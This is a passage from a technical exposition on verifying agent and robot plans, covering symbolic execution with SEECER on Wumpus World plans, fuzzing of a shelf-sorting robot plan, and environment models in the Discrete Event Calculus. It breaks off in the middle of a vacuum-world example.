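Meywerk's mock for `perform` contains such branches, for example in the cases for grabbing and shooting. Whether they add work depends on the plan. If the plan checks for a stench right after the shot and branches on the result, the state would have split there anyway. If the plan turns back whether or not the arrow hit, SEECER explores two paths on which the agent does the same thing.

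*A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* describes an alternative for such cases. Many solvers accept expressions of the form ite(*c*, *t*, *f*), short for "if-then-else", which equal *t* if *c* is true and *f* otherwise. Instead of splitting at a grab, an engine could store

has_gold = ite(agent is in the gold's room, true, has_gold)

and continue with a single state. The drawback is that the formulas grow, and every later query that involves `has_gold` has to deal with both possibilities. The work moves from the search to the solver, and whether that is a good trade depends on how often the program uses the variable afterwards.

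### A missing "not"

One of Meywerk's two test plans, the Column-wise Plan, uses a function called `is-neighborhood-safe` to decide whether the agent may explore further from its current room. In condensed form:

```
is-neighborhood-safe():
    if breeze:          return false
    if no stench:       return true
    if not has-arrow:   return false
    shoot
    has-arrow = false
    return not stench
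```

The last line encodes the inference from the missed shot in the Wumpus World example, that the neighbourhood is safe only if the stench has gone. An earlier, faulty version of the plan lacks the "not" in that line.

A three by three grid without pits illustrates how the engine handles this function. The agent is in (0,0), faces north and still has its arrow. The Wumpus is in an unknown room (*x*, *y*) other than the entrance.

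There are no pits, so the test for a breeze is false and needs no query. The test for a stench is the formula *x* + *y* = 1. Both answers are possible, so the state splits. On the path without a stench, the function returns true. On the path with a stench, the Wumpus is in (0,1) or (1,0). The value of `has-arrow` is known, so the next test doesn't split the state.

Then the agent shoots, and the state splits inside the mock. If *x* = 0, the Wumpus is straight ahead in (0,1), the arrow kills it and the stench disappears. Otherwise the Wumpus is in (1,0), and the arrow flies north and hits the wall. In total there are three paths:

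| Position of the Wumpus | What happens | Correct version returns | Without the "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | The arrow hits | safe | unsafe |
| (1,0) | The arrow misses | unsafe | safe |
| Any of the other six rooms | No stench, no shot | safe | safe |

Without the "not", the function is wrong whether the agent's shot hits or misses. After a hit, the agent avoids rooms that have just become safe. No safety assertion catches this, since the agent is only being too cautious. After a miss, the function marks the neighbouring rooms as safe even though one of them contains a live Wumpus.

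Even then the next step may be harmless. The arrow has just flown north through the whole column without hitting anything, so the agent can follow it without meeting the Wumpus. But after exploring a column northwards, the Column-wise Plan returns to the column's southernmost room and moves one column east. If the plan still relies on the answer it got in (0,0), that move takes the agent into (1,0), where the Wumpus eats it. The safety assertion fails there, several actions after the wrong answer, and the counterexample is a dungeon with the Wumpus in (1,0).

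A consistency assertion right after the function call would catch the bug before the agent moves. It would check that if the answer is "safe", no neighbouring room contains a live Wumpus.

Meywerk ran the faulty plan on every combination of grid size and number of pits, and SEECER found a counterexample in less than a second each time. Proofs for the corrected plan took far longer because they must cover every path.

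### Loops and hard arithmetic

The examples so far have finite trees, but a plan with a loop may have an infinite one. Suppose an agent walks north until it perceives a bump. The loop causes no splits if the grid size is known, but if the size is a symbol *n*, the state splits on every iteration. The finished paths then have the conditions *n* = 2, *n* = 3, *n* = 4 and so on without end.

Depth-first search never finishes a path if the scheduler always continues with the copy that hasn't reached the wall yet. If the plan had a bug in the line after the loop, a dungeon of two by two rooms would be enough to show it, but SEECER would never reach that line, because the copy for *n* = 2 would wait forever. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* reports that some engines therefore search breadth first, despite the memory it takes. KLEE, an engine for ordinary software, picks paths partly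 at random and favours those it has explored less.

Changing the order doesn't make the tree finite, though. In KLEE, too, each further iteration creates a new path with its own constraints, even though the program returns to the same line. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) still treats the resulting large number of states as a central problem of the method.

The usual remedy is to limit the number of iterations, according to *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025). With a limit of ten, the engine finishes but checks only small grids, so it misses any bug that needs a larger one. Meywerk's experiments also cover only certain grid sizes, but Meywerk states them as part of the result. A loop invariant avoids the restriction. It is a statement that is true before the loop and remains true after each iteration, such as "the agent is in column 0 and every room behind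 it is free of pits". An invariant covers any number of iterations, but a person or another algorithm has to find it.

A plan can also keep SEECER running without any splits. If the agent walks in circles in a dungeon where everything is known, the interpreter keeps executing instructions and never returns to the scheduler. The cap on the number of actions stops this.

Arithmetic can cause trouble too. The queries in the dungeon are linear, but a modeller might express "next door" as

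(*x* − *a*)² + (*y* − *b*)² = 1

This is just as correct on a grid, since two rooms are neighbours exactly when the distance between their coordinates is 1, but the formula now multiplies unknown integers by each other. This does little harm in the dungeon, because every coordinate has a small range and the solver could try all the values. Without such bounds, no algorithm can decide all formulas of this kind. The *Survey* points out that no algorithm can decide all formulas over real numbers with trigonometric functions either. Such formulas come up as soon as a robot turns by an unknown angle.

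If the solver fails to decide a branch condition, the engine can follow both directions. It may then explore a path that no real run takes and raise a false alarm, but it won't miss a violation. The *Survey* describes an engine that does this deliberately for operations that are slow to solve, such as division, and checks whether a path is possible only if it finds an error there. If the solver fails to decide an assertion, the engine has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so the result for that plan is inconclusive.

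### Why no method settles every plan

Better search strategies and faster solvers would help with many plans, but they can't help with all of them. Consider the following plan, in a dungeon where the agent knows exactly where the pit is:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
walk into the pit
```

The agent dies if and only if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Whether such a number exists has been an open question since Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler discussed it in 1742. A verifier that could decide the safety of every plan would have to answer it to verify this four-line plan.

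The same argument works with any computation in place of the loop. The plan is then unsafe if and only if the computation ends, so a verifier that is always right and always finishes could determine, for every computation, whether it ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. CPL is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation a computer can carry out, so the result applies to CPL plans and to every method of verifying them, including symbolic execution.

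The result doesn't prevent proofs about particular plans. In the Wumpus World the grid is finite and nothing happens by chance, so a plan that stops in every dungeon has only finitely many feasible paths, and SEECER will finish given enough time. Meywerk attributes searches that don't end or end inconclusively to plans that don't terminate and to complicated arithmetic. Only severe restrictions on what plans may contain would rule out such cases in advance.

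Researchers who work on Golog, a logic-based language for programming agents, have tried that. According to *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), verification is undecidable for Golog in general, and an early automatic verifier could run forever. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) lists restrictions under which an algorithm always finds the answer. One combination allows only two variables in the logical formulas, lets each action affect only the objects it names, and lets the program choose only from finite sets. Another limits the number of objects in any situation. The Bremen group left CPL unrestricted, so its verifier may fail to finish.

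Plans that branch on degrees of belief are harder still. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) studies programs in which every action and sensor reading can be wrong and every test refers to what the agent believes. In its example, a robot looks for coffee in a corridor. It uses its sensor until it is confident enough about its position, moves one unit east, and repeats this until it is certain that it has reached the coffee. The sensor reports coffee with probability 0.8 when the robot is in the right place and 0.1 when it is one unit away, but the robot believes that the sensor is never wrong.

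The number of paths no longer has a ceiling here, because each reading can have either outcome and the same starting position can therefore lead to many different runs. The questions also change. Liu and Lakemeyer ask, for example, whether the robot will almost certainly become convinced at some point that it has found the coffee. An assertion at one point of one path can't express this, because the question involves probabilities and runs of unlimited length. They call their answer to the general problem "strongly negative", since verifying belief programs is undecidable even if each action has the same effect in every situation. They did find one special case that an algorithm can always decide.

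## How many paths there are and how long a proof takes

Meywerk tested SEECER on two plans for the Wumpus World and recorded how many paths each proof needed and how long it took.

In the Slalom Plan, the agent walks north through the first column, south through the second, and so on. If it perceives a glitter, it grabs the gold and walks back the way it came. If it perceives a stench, it shoots. If it perceives a breeze, or has no arrow left, it gives up and goes home. In the Column-wise Plan, which contains the function `is-neighborhood-safe`, a breeze or a stench keeps the agent out of some rooms, but it then continues with the next column.

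Meywerk gave each proof up to eight hours on a 3.5 GHz Intel machine. SEECER used Z3 as its solver, in a mode that keeps the constraints of the current path on a stack. It adds one constraint to the stack when it follows a branch and removes constraints when it returns to an earlier alternative. Z3 can therefore reuse much of its earlier work, which suits a depth-first search.

In an earlier, faulty version of the Slalom Plan, the agent takes a wrong route out of the dungeon, which may lead through unsafe rooms. As with the missing "not" in the Column-wise Plan, SEECER found a counterexample in less than a second for every grid size and number of pits. Presumably both bugs are dangerous in many dungeons, so the search soon finds a dungeon where the plan fails. A bug that needs a rare arrangement could be on the last path SEECER explores, and finding it would then take about as long as a proof.

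For the correct versions, this table gives the number of paths and the time for half of the grid sizes:

| Plan | Pits | 4 × 4 | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | 0 | 22 (3 s) | 58 (14 s) | 110 (46 s) | 178 (2 min) |
| Slalom | 1 | 31 (5 s) | 85 (32 s) | 163 (2 min) | 265 (6 min) |
| Slalom | 5 | 19 (7 s) | 73 (1 min) | 151 (5 min) | 253, printed as 153 (16 min) |
| Column-wise | 0 | 13 (4 s) | 33 (26 s) | 61 (2 min) | 97 (4 min) |
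| Column-wise | 1 | 102 (40 s) | 722 (12 min) | 2,670 (1 h 33 min) | 7,146 (7 h 56 min) |
| Column-wise | 5 | 115 (1 min) | 10,357 (3 h 49 min) | over 8 h | over 8 h |

Verification of the Column-wise Plan also ran out of time on the 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 grids with five pits. With one pit, it finished four minutes before the time limit on the largest grid.

### Why one plan has so many more paths

The size of the grid matters less than what the plan does with its percepts. With one pit, going from a 4 × 4 grid to a 10 × 10 grid multiplies the paths of the Slalom Plan by about 9 and those of the Column-wise Plan by 70. Meywerk puts the difference down to the larger amount of branching in the Column-wise Plan. The path counts are regular enough to show how the branching has this effect. (The formulas below come from fitting the published counts.)

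With one pit, the Slalom Plan has three paths for every room outside the last column, minus five. The largest grid has 90 such rooms, which gives 3 × 90 − 5 = 265 paths. The last column adds no paths because each of its rooms is next to a room in the second-last column. By the time the agent reaches the end of that second-last column, it has stood next to every room it hasn't entered, so it would already have perceived a breeze and turned back if there were a pit.

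The dissertation's count of 153 paths for five pits on the 10 × 10 grid is almost certainly a misprint. It is lower than the 199 on the 9 × 9 grid, and everywhere else from 4 × 4 upwards, the count for five pits is exactly 12 below the count for one pit, which would make this one 253. The same reasoning explains the difference of 12. A single pit can be in the room where the agent would enter the last column, so that the agent perceives no breeze until the end of the column before. Five pits can't all be in that room, so the latest possible first breeze comes four rooms earlier, and each of those four rooms accounts for three paths.

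Without pits, the Slalom Plan has about two paths per room instead of three. The agent goes home at the first breeze, so adding a pit gives the run about one more way to end in each room. Four further pits add no paths, because the agent responds the same way whether the breeze comes from one pit or several.

In the Column-wise Plan, the agent carries on after a breeze, and what it finds out about the pit combines with what it finds out about the Wumpus. Without pits, this plan has *n*² − 3 paths on an *n* × *n* grid, roughly one for each room the Wumpus could be in. With one pit, it has

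*n*⁴ − 3*n*³ + 18*n* − 34

paths from the 4 × 4 grid upwards. The leading term is what we would expect if nearly every combination of a Wumpus position and a pit position had its own path. On the 10 × 10 grid there are 99 × 98 = 9,702 such combinations, and SEECER explores 7,146 paths. A pit adds to the paths of the Slalom Plan but multiplies those of the Column-wise Plan.

With one pit, the run times of the Column-wise Plan grow more slowly than exponentially, although Meywerk describes the plan's run times as exponential. Exponential growth would multiply the time by the same factor with each step up in grid size, but the factor falls from 4.5 (4 × 4 to 5 × 5) to 2.2 (9 × 9 to 10 × 10). Even so, doubling the side of the grid from 5 to 10 multiplies the time by roughly 160, and if the next doubling did the same, a 20 × 20 grid would take more than seven weeks.

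Adding pits lengthens the proof for this plan even more than enlarging the grid does, as Meywerk also observes. A 6 × 6 grid with five pits takes more than twice as long as an 8 × 8 grid with one.

### The cost of a path

Run time depends on how long each path takes as well as how many paths there are. With one pit, verifying the Column-wise Plan takes about a quarter of a second per path on the smallest grid and four seconds per path on the largest. On a larger grid the agent walks further and perceives more often, so each path involves more queries, and the path condition in each query is longer.

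The Slalom Plan shows the same effect with pits. On the 10 × 10 grid, it has slightly fewer paths with five pits than with one, but the proof takes almost three times as long. With five pits, each breeze depends on ten unknown coordinates instead of two, and each safety assertion has to rule out all five pits.

Some of this work may be unnecessary. The model gives each pit its own pair of symbols, so swapping the first pit with the second produces a different assignment but the same dungeon. Five pits can be ordered in 120 ways, and the model doesn't state that they are interchangeable. A modeller could add the assumption that the pits are listed in a fixed order, for example from west to east and, within a column, from south to north. This would exclude 119 of every 120 assignments without excluding any dungeon. Only an experiment could show whether it would make Z3 faster.

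### Paths compared with dungeons

On a 10 × 10 grid with one pit, the Slalom Plan covers all 941,094 dungeon arrangements with 265 paths, or about 3,550 arrangements per path. The Column-wise Plan covers them with 7,146 paths, or about 130 per path.

For the Column-wise Plan with one pit, running the plan in every dungeon would probably have been faster than symbolic execution, and it would have been just as much of a proof. Meywerk did not make this comparison, but the symbolic proof took 7 hours and 56 minutes, which is roughly 30 milliseconds for each of the 941,094 dungeons. An ordinary Lisp program could probably simulate a whole run in less time than that, because the mock only changes a few variables per action.

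With five pits, a 10 × 10 grid has about 625 billion arrangements, even if we count the pits as interchangeable. SEECER proved the Slalom Plan safe in all of them in 16 minutes. To match that time, the simple program would have to check a dungeon every 1.5 billionths of a second, which is less time than a processor needs for a handful of instructions.

Symbolic execution is most useful when there are many unknowns and the plan reacts to few of them. It's also useful when the unknowns are real numbers, such as the position of a cup on a table, because nobody can list all the cases.

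### Merging states

SEECER had none of the usual optimisations in these experiments. For future work, Meywerk suggests state merging, state subsumption and concolic execution, three established ways to scale symbolic execution, and says the difficulty with all three is combining them with the environment model.

State merging joins two states that have reached the same instruction. The new path condition is "the first condition or the second", and if a variable differs between the two states, its new value is an if-then-else expression.

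The function `is-neighborhood-safe` is a good candidate. In the 3 × 3 dungeon without pits, it returned "safe" on two paths. On one, the arrow had killed the Wumpus in (0,1). On the other, there was no stench and the agent never shot. An engine could merge these two states after the function returns. With the Wumpus initially in (*x*, *y*), the path condition would become

(*x* = 0 ∧ *y* = 1) ∨ *x* + *y* ≠ 1

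and the variable for the arrow would become

has_arrow = ite(*x* = 0 ∧ *y* = 1, false, true)

The engine would then follow the agent into the next room once instead of twice. If the agent later perceives a stench, the solver can infer that the Wumpus is still alive and that the agent therefore still has its arrow, so the next test of `has-arrow` doesn't cause a split.

The result is still a proof, because the merged state represents exactly the same dungeons as the two original states together. But merging makes the queries longer, and Z3 already needs seconds per path in the larger dungeons.

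Merging also works poorly with depth-first search. Two states can merge only if both exist at the same time, so Meywerk notes that the engine needs many active states. In SEECER, the first state no longer exists by the time the second reaches the end of the function. The engine would have to hold states at certain points until others arrive, which would use up some of the memory that depth-first search saves. For plans whose actions can fail, SEECER later gained a simpler variant called state caching, which only recognises identical states.

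### Dropping states that are already covered

State subsumption avoids exploring the same situation twice. When a state reaches an instruction, the engine checks whether it has already explored a more general state there, meaning one that covers every situation the new state represents. If it has, the new state can't lead to a new violation, so the engine drops it.

For ordinary programs this can save a lot of work, especially in loops. In the Wumpus World it would save less, because each dungeon belongs to exactly one path. The pits never move, and the environment model stores their positions until the end of the run. Two states on different paths therefore represent different dungeons, and neither can cover the other as long as the model stores everything that distinguishes those dungeons.

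Two paths can reach matching states only when the differences between them no longer matter. Once the agent has killed the Wumpus, for example, the room the Wumpus was in is irrelevant, and two paths that differ only in that room may lead to the same situation. The same is true of the gold's position once the agent has picked it up. To find such matches, the engine must ignore the old positions when it compares states, so it has to determine which parts of the path condition still matter. Pits remain in the model even when the agent has left them far behind, so to ignore them the engine would have to establish that the agent can no longer reach them.

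The livelock assertion also makes it harder to match states, because otherwise identical states can differ in its counter. The engine could treat a new state as covered if the old state had used at least as many actions, but a plain equality test would miss the match.

If the engine compares states exactly, subsumption takes time and memory but doesn't weaken the proof. Some engines save more work by comparing only a rough description of each state, such as "the agent is in column 3 and has its arrow". They may then drop a state that differs from the old one in a way that matters, and miss a bug.

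### Mixing concrete and symbolic runs

Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") starts with an ordinary run of the program on one input, during which the engine records the condition at each branch as a formula. The engine then negates one of these conditions, keeps the ones before it, and uses the solver to look for an input that satisfies all of them. If the solver finds one, the engine runs the program on that input next.

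The two by two dungeon with one pit shows how this works. Suppose the engine first tries the pit in (1,1). The agent perceives no breeze at the entrance, walks north, perceives a breeze, walks back and climbs out. If the engine records the two safety assertions as branches as well, it has four conditions to reverse:

- A breeze at the entrance is possible, for example with the pit in (1,0).
- A pit in (0,1) is impossible, because there was no breeze at the entrance.
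- No breeze in (0,1) is impossible on this grid.
- A pit in (0,0) is impossible, because the assumptions exclude it.

The engine runs the plan again with the pit in (1,0). The agent perceives a breeze and climbs out, which leaves no new branch to reverse. The engine has now proved the plan safe with two runs and four queries, compared with six queries for the original method. It needs fewer queries because a concrete run already shows that the branch it follows is feasible.

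Concolic execution still has to cover the same number of paths, so the Column-wise Plan would need 7,146 runs for the largest grid with one pit. It scales better mainly because the engine can use the value from the concrete run and carry on when a formula is too hard for the solver, or when the program calls code that the engine can't analyse. For a robot, such code might be a motion planner or a simulator for which nobody has written a mock.

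But the shortcut restricts the search. If a motion planner finds a route in the concrete run and the engine treats "a route exists" as a fixed fact, the search leaves out the arrangements in which there is no route. This is why Meywerk says concolic execution gives up some completeness. Any violation the engine finds in a concrete run is real with respect to the simulator or mock, but it may find none because it fixed a value that should have varied.

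### Fuzzing when a proof is out of reach

When a plan is too complex to verify, *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Plan-Based Robotics* (Meywerk, Herdt and Drechsler, 2023) proposes testing it in many automatically generated environments instead. Fuzzing comes from computer security, where testers feed semi-random data to a program and wait for it to fail. A coverage-guided fuzzer also measures which parts of the program each test executes, and prioritizes modifying inputs that reached new parts.

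A fuzzer produces a string of bytes, which must be translated into a room with objects to test a robot plan. Meywerk and colleagues keep the walls and large furniture fixed and translate the bytes into small objects. In their experiment, two bytes describe each object. The first determines its type and the surface it stands on, and the second determines its position on that surface. There are three types, four surfaces and 256 positions per surface, so a single object has 3,072 possibilities. The fuzzer can add another object to the room by adding two bytes.

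SEECER then runs the plan with ordinary values instead of symbols, and without a solver. CRAM's fast simulator, which is based on a physics engine, replaces the mock, and the plan controls a robot in it. When the plan ends, the program checks whether the objects are where they should be, reports any errors, and gets new bytes from the fuzzer.

The test plan sorts milk, cereal and bowls onto three shelf boards. It first clears the shelf by moving everything to a table, and then carries each object to the board for its type, two at a time where possible. The plan has 1,785 bytecode instructions, 52 of them branches. Meywerk ran the fuzzer 30 times for five hours each. Every run found the same seven errors, though after very different times:

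| Error | Fastest run | Slowest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object on the table from the start stays there | 11 s | 89 s | 45 s |
| Object one board too high | 10 s | 122 s | 57 s |
| Object two boards too high | 13 s | 315 s | 102 s |
| Object that the robot moved to the table stays there | 8 s | 528 s | 109 s |
| Object at the back edge of the shelf goes unnoticed | 8 s | 511 s | 169 s |
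| Object one board too low | 125 s | 3,348 s | 714 s |
| Object two boards too low | 411 s | 9,517 s | 2,336 s |

Three of these errors happen because another object or the shelf board blocks the robot's view of an object. The others come from a mistake in the plan's logic or from inaccurate placing. A household mock as idealised as the one for the Wumpus World would hide the errors from blocked views or inaccurate placing, so fuzzing in a simulator can be worthwhile even for a plan that SEECER has proved safe. But the simulator also simplifies things. To save time, it moves the robot to its destination instantly, so obstacles on the way don't necessarily stop it, and Meywerk had to add checks for this.

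### When to stop testing

A fuzzer can run forever, so the tester needs a way to decide when to stop. The usual measures are instruction coverage, the share of instructions that at least one test has executed, and branch coverage, the share of branch outcomes that have occurred. In Meywerk's experiment, instruction coverage peaked at 95.0% and branch coverage at 97.1% after 98 seconds on average, and the rest of the code was unreachable.

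Each of the 30 runs found seven errors, 210 in total. Stopping each run when both measures had peaked would have missed 94 of them. The error that took longest to find, an object two boards too low, turned up after the peak in every run. As with the three-line dungeon fragment, a test can execute a faulty line and still pass.

Meywerk and colleagues therefore introduce action coverage, which counts the different actions the robot has carried out. The same action with different parameters counts separately, so placing milk on the top board with the left arm is distinct from placing a bowl there with the right. If a parameter, such as a position in the room, can take too many values, the tester groups similar values. The sorting plan has 87 groups, 72 of them for placing objects.

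Action coverage took 6,802 seconds on average to reach its highest value, and only 2 of the 210 errors turned up later. Meywerk concludes that action coverage is a better sign of thorough testing. This is plausible, but the comparison favours any measure that rises slowly. The fuzzer had almost 70 times as long to find errors before action coverage peaked, so fewer were left to find. A fairer test would count the errors found by test sets of the same size, some with high action coverage and some with low.

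The measure also doesn't show whether an action is missing because the plan can't carry it out or because the fuzzer just hasn't produced the right room yet. Its highest value was 59.3%, because the plan can't carry out some of the actions that the groups describe. Meywerk established this by inspecting the plan.

The choice among the three measures for guiding the fuzzer made no clear difference. Meywerk suspects that this fuzzer, libFuzzer, isn't very sensitive to the choice. The experiment had no unguided run, so it doesn't show whether purely random rooms would have exposed the seven errors just as quickly.

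Fuzzing can't show that no errors remain, however long it runs. In the slowest run, it took 2 hours and 38 minutes to find the seventh error, an object two boards too low. If Meywerk had stopped that run after two hours, it would have reported six errors, and a tester with no other runs to compare would not have known about the seventh.

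## Describing the environment in logic instead of code

The mock for the Wumpus World works only with dungeon plans, and its conditions can split a path even when the plan does the same thing on both sides. Both drawbacks come from writing the environment as a program. A logical description states which courses of events are possible instead of computing them, and a solver can reason about all of them in a single formula. Roboticists have long used such descriptions to find plans, and Meywerk wanted environment models that could be used for both planning and verification.

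Meywerk chose the Discrete Event Calculus (DEC) as the language. Mueller introduced it in 2004 in *Event Calculus Reasoning Through Satisfiability*, adapting an older logic of events so that time passes in whole steps. Many rules of the older logic relate three moments, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of moments. With 20 moments, each of these rules has 8,000 cases. In DEC, most rules only need to relate one moment to the next, so 20 cases are enough.

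### Events, fluents and timepoints

A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as "room 1 is dirty". An event is something that happens, usually an action of the robot. Timepoints are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and an event at one timepoint takes effect at the next. Four predicates connect them:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| HoldsAt(*f*, *t*) | Fluent *f* is true at timepoint *t* |
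| Happens(*a*, *t*) | Event *a* happens at timepoint *t* |
| Initiates(*a*, *f*, *t*) | If *a* happens at *t*, then *f* is true at *t* + 1 |
| Terminates(*a*, *f*, *t*) | If *a* happens at *t*, then *f* is false at *t* + 1 |

Meywerk explains the calculus with the vacuum world, another textbook exercise. A robot vacuum cleaner lives in two rooms, with room 1 on the left and room 2 on the right, and each room is either dirty or clean. The fluents are RobotIn(1), RobotIn(2), Dirty(1) and Dirty(2), and the actions are GoLeft, GoRight and CleanRoom. One constraint states that the robot is in exactly one room at every timepoint. The effects of going left and cleaning look like this:

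```
HoldsAt(RobotIn(r), t) and r ≠ 1  implies
    Initiates(GoLeft, RobotIn(r - 1), t) and
    Terminates(GoLeft, RobotIn(r), t)

HoldsAt(RobotIn(r), t)  implies
    Terminates(CleanRoom, Dirty(r), t)
```

The rule for GoRight is the mirror image of the rule for GoLeft.

Actions in the DEC have no preconditions, so any action can happen in any state, but its effects depend on the state. For example, a robot in room 1 can perform GoLeft, and nothing changes.

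The condition *r* ≠ 1 is easy to forget. If it is missing, GoLeft would take the robot out of room 1 without putting it in another room, which contradicts the constraint that the robot is always in exactly one room. The solver would then find no possible course of events in which the robot starts in room 1 and goes left, so a verifier checking a plan that begins with GoLeft would skip half of the initial configurations without warning.

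### Inertia and circumscription

Suppose the robot goes left, cleans, goes right and cleans again, at timepoints 0 to 3. Both rooms should be clean at timepoint 4, but this doesn't follow from the rules above. Room 1 is clean right after the robot cleans it, but no rule implies that it is still clean two steps later.

The DEC closes this gap with axioms for inertia, the principle that facts stay as they are unless an event changes them. For a fluent that is true, the axiom reads:

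HoldsAt(*f*, *t*) ∧ no event that happens at *t* terminates *f* ⇒ HoldsAt(*f*, *t* + 1)

A matching axiom keeps false fluents false until an event initiates them. Without inertia, the modeller would have to state separately that cleaning doesn't move the robot, that moving doesn't clean a room, and so on for every fluent that each action leaves unchanged. In a model with 10 actions and 16 fluents, the modeller would have to consider 160 action-fluent pairs.

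Another gap is that the statement "GoLeft happens at timepoint 0" doesn't rule out something else happening at timepoint 0. Suppose the robot starts in room 1, and a solver searching for a safety violation adds a GoRight at timepoint 0. GoLeft has no effect in room 1, so the robot moves to room 2, cleans it twice, and leaves room 1 dirty. This is a false alarm, since the robot never performed that GoRight.

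Circumscription prevents it. To circumscribe a predicate is to make it false wherever the description doesn't force it to be true. Mueller computes this by turning "if" into "if and only if":

Happens(*a*, *t*) ⇔ (*a* = GoLeft ∧ *t* = 0) ∨ (*a* = CleanRoom ∧ *t* = 1) ∨ (*a* = GoRight ∧ *t* = 2) ∨ (*a* = CleanRoom ∧ *t* = 3)

Now only these four events happen. Mueller treats Initiates and Terminates the same way, so an action has only the effects somebody wrote down.

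These defaults keep descriptions short, but they turn every forgotten effect into a claim that there is no effect. If the real robot's wheels carry dirt between the rooms and the modeller doesn't think of it, the model implies that moving never makes a room dirty. In *Simulation-Based Debugging of Formal Environment Models*, Meywerk, Niedzwiecki and colleagues found such omissions in a kitchen model by comparing it with a simulator.

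A modeller can also exempt a fluent from inertia. In Mueller's example, an equation determines an object's height at each timepoint while it falls, and the height becomes subject to inertia again when the object hits the ground. Meywerk's version of the calculus leaves out such gradual change but keeps the exemption.

### Checking a fixed sequence of actions

The four-action sequence has no branches, so a solver can check it without symbolic execution. The property to check is that no room is dirty at timepoint 4:

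*P*₁: for every room *r*, ¬HoldsAt(Dirty(*r*), 4)

Meywerk looks for a counterexample to it. The description gets a new symbol *U*, short for "unsafe", and the rule that *U* is true if *P*₁ is false. The solver then has to satisfy all of the following together:

- the axioms of the DEC;
- the description of the vacuum world;
- the four events, with Happens circumscribed;
- the rule ¬*P*₁ ⇒ *U*, with *U* circumscribed;
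- *U* itself.

In logic, an assignment that satisfies all of this is called a model. It gives every fluent a truth value at every timepoint, so it describes a complete history of the world in which the robot has broken the property. If there is no model, the sequence is safe. Several properties can each have their own rule with the same *U*, so a single search covers them all.

Circumscribing *U* is essential because the rule alone makes *U* true when there is a violation but also allows it to be true without one. The solver could then satisfy the formula with a safe history, and every sequence would look unsafe.

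The initial state is not on the list because nobody has to specify it. The robot can start in either room, and each room can be dirty or clean, so there are eight initial configurations. The solver can choose any of them. In all eight, the robot is in room 1 after GoLeft, cleans it, moves to room 2 and cleans that. There is therefore no model, and the sequence is safe wherever the robot starts.

If the programmer leaves out GoLeft, the solver finds a model. In it, the robot starts in room 2, cleans it, tries to go right, and cleans room 2 again. Room 1 is dirty at the start and stays dirty. The sequence fails in two of the eight configurations, and the model includes the state of both rooms at every step, which makes the mistake easy to find.

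The search is a plain satisfiability problem, without arithmetic. Since there are only two rooms and five timepoints, a program can replace "for every room" with separate statements about room 1 and room 2, and do the same for timepoints. This is called grounding. After grounding, each combination of a predicate with particular values is a Boolean variable. For instance, the four fluents at five timepoints give 20 variables for HoldsAt. Meywerk used an existing open-source program, the DEC reasoner, for this. According to its project page, *Commonsense Reasoning with the Discrete Event Calculus Reasoner*, it can be used for planning and comes with 99 examples.

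To find a plan, the reasoner leaves the events open and requires the goal to be true at the end. If the initial state is unknown, this can produce a plan that works from only some initial states. For example, the solver may propose "Clean, go right, clean", which reaches the goal only if the robot starts in room 1. Mueller's method therefore runs the solver again with the proposed events fixed and the goal negated, which is the same check that Meywerk uses for verification. The solver finds that the plan fails when the robot starts in room 2, so the method rejects it.

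### Adding the description to the execution state

A CPL plan can branch on what the agent perceives, so its actions are not known in advance. Meywerk therefore extended SEECER into DEC-SEECER, which carries a DEC description along each path.

Each execution state now holds a DEC description *E* alongside the path condition *pc* and the other items. At the start, *E* contains the axioms, the environment description and the rules for *U*, but no events. What happens next depends on the instruction:

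- Ordinary Lisp instructions, such as additions, work as before and leave *E* alone.
- A call to `perform` adds an event to *E*. The first action on a path happens at timepoint 0, the next at timepoint 1, and so on. The call also puts a return value on the stack.
- At a conditional jump with condition *c*, the engine asks the solver whether *pc* ∧ *E* ∧ *c* is satisfiable, and whether *pc* ∧ *E* ∧ ¬*c* is. If both are, the state splits.

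After each action, DEC-SEECER also checks safety, by asking whether

*pc* ∧ *E* ∧ *U*

is satisfiable. If it is, there is an initial configuration that leads down this path and breaks a property.

In these queries, *E* stands for the grounded version of the environment description, which the DEC reasoner produces. The plan's variables and the grounded description's Boolean variables have different names, so DEC-SEECER adds equations that link them. The Z3 solver then handles the plan and the description together. The plan may still do arithmetic with integers and real numbers, but everything about the environment is either true or false.

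The mock for `perform` no longer needs a case for each action. It passes the action's name to the description, whose rules determine the effects.

The DEC suits symbolic execution better than some related formalisms. The situation calculus, an older logic for actions, represents all possible histories of the world as a tree. A DEC description represents a single timeline, and since symbolic execution already produces a tree of paths, each path can have its own timeline. Planning languages such as PDDL are more limited, which makes reasoning faster and often allows proofs that cover an unlimited period. But Meywerk points out that it is hard to describe chance, indirect effects and several agents acting at once in these languages.

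The DEC reasoner handles only a limited number of timepoints, which is enough here because a path that has performed *k* actions needs only timepoints 0 to *k*. Grounding always turns the environment into a finite Boolean formula, so only the plan itself can make a search endless or inconclusive.

### The vacuum plan

To let the robot react to dirt, Meywerk adds an action Detect and a fluent ReturnVal to the vacuum world. Detect makes ReturnVal true if the robot's current room is dirty and false if it is clean. The plan, in simplified notation, is:

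```
go left
dirty = detect
if dirty: clean
go right
dirty = detect
if dirty: clean
```

The plan has to leave both rooms clean, as before, and it also has to satisfy a new property:

*P*₂: the robot never cleans a room that is already clean

The plan needs perception because the fixed sequence above violates *P*₂ in six of the eight initial configurations, those where at least one room starts clean.

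When DEC-SEECER begins, the starting room and which rooms are dirty are unknown. The first call adds Happens(GoLeft, 0) to *E*, and the second adds Happens(Detect, 1). The variable `dirty` now holds the formula HoldsAt(ReturnVal, 2), which is true exactly when room 1 was dirty at timepoint 1. Both outcomes are possible at the first `if`, so the state splits.

On the path where `dirty` is true, the robot cleans at timepoint 2, and the safety query becomes

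HoldsAt(ReturnVal, 2) ∧ *E* ∧ *U*

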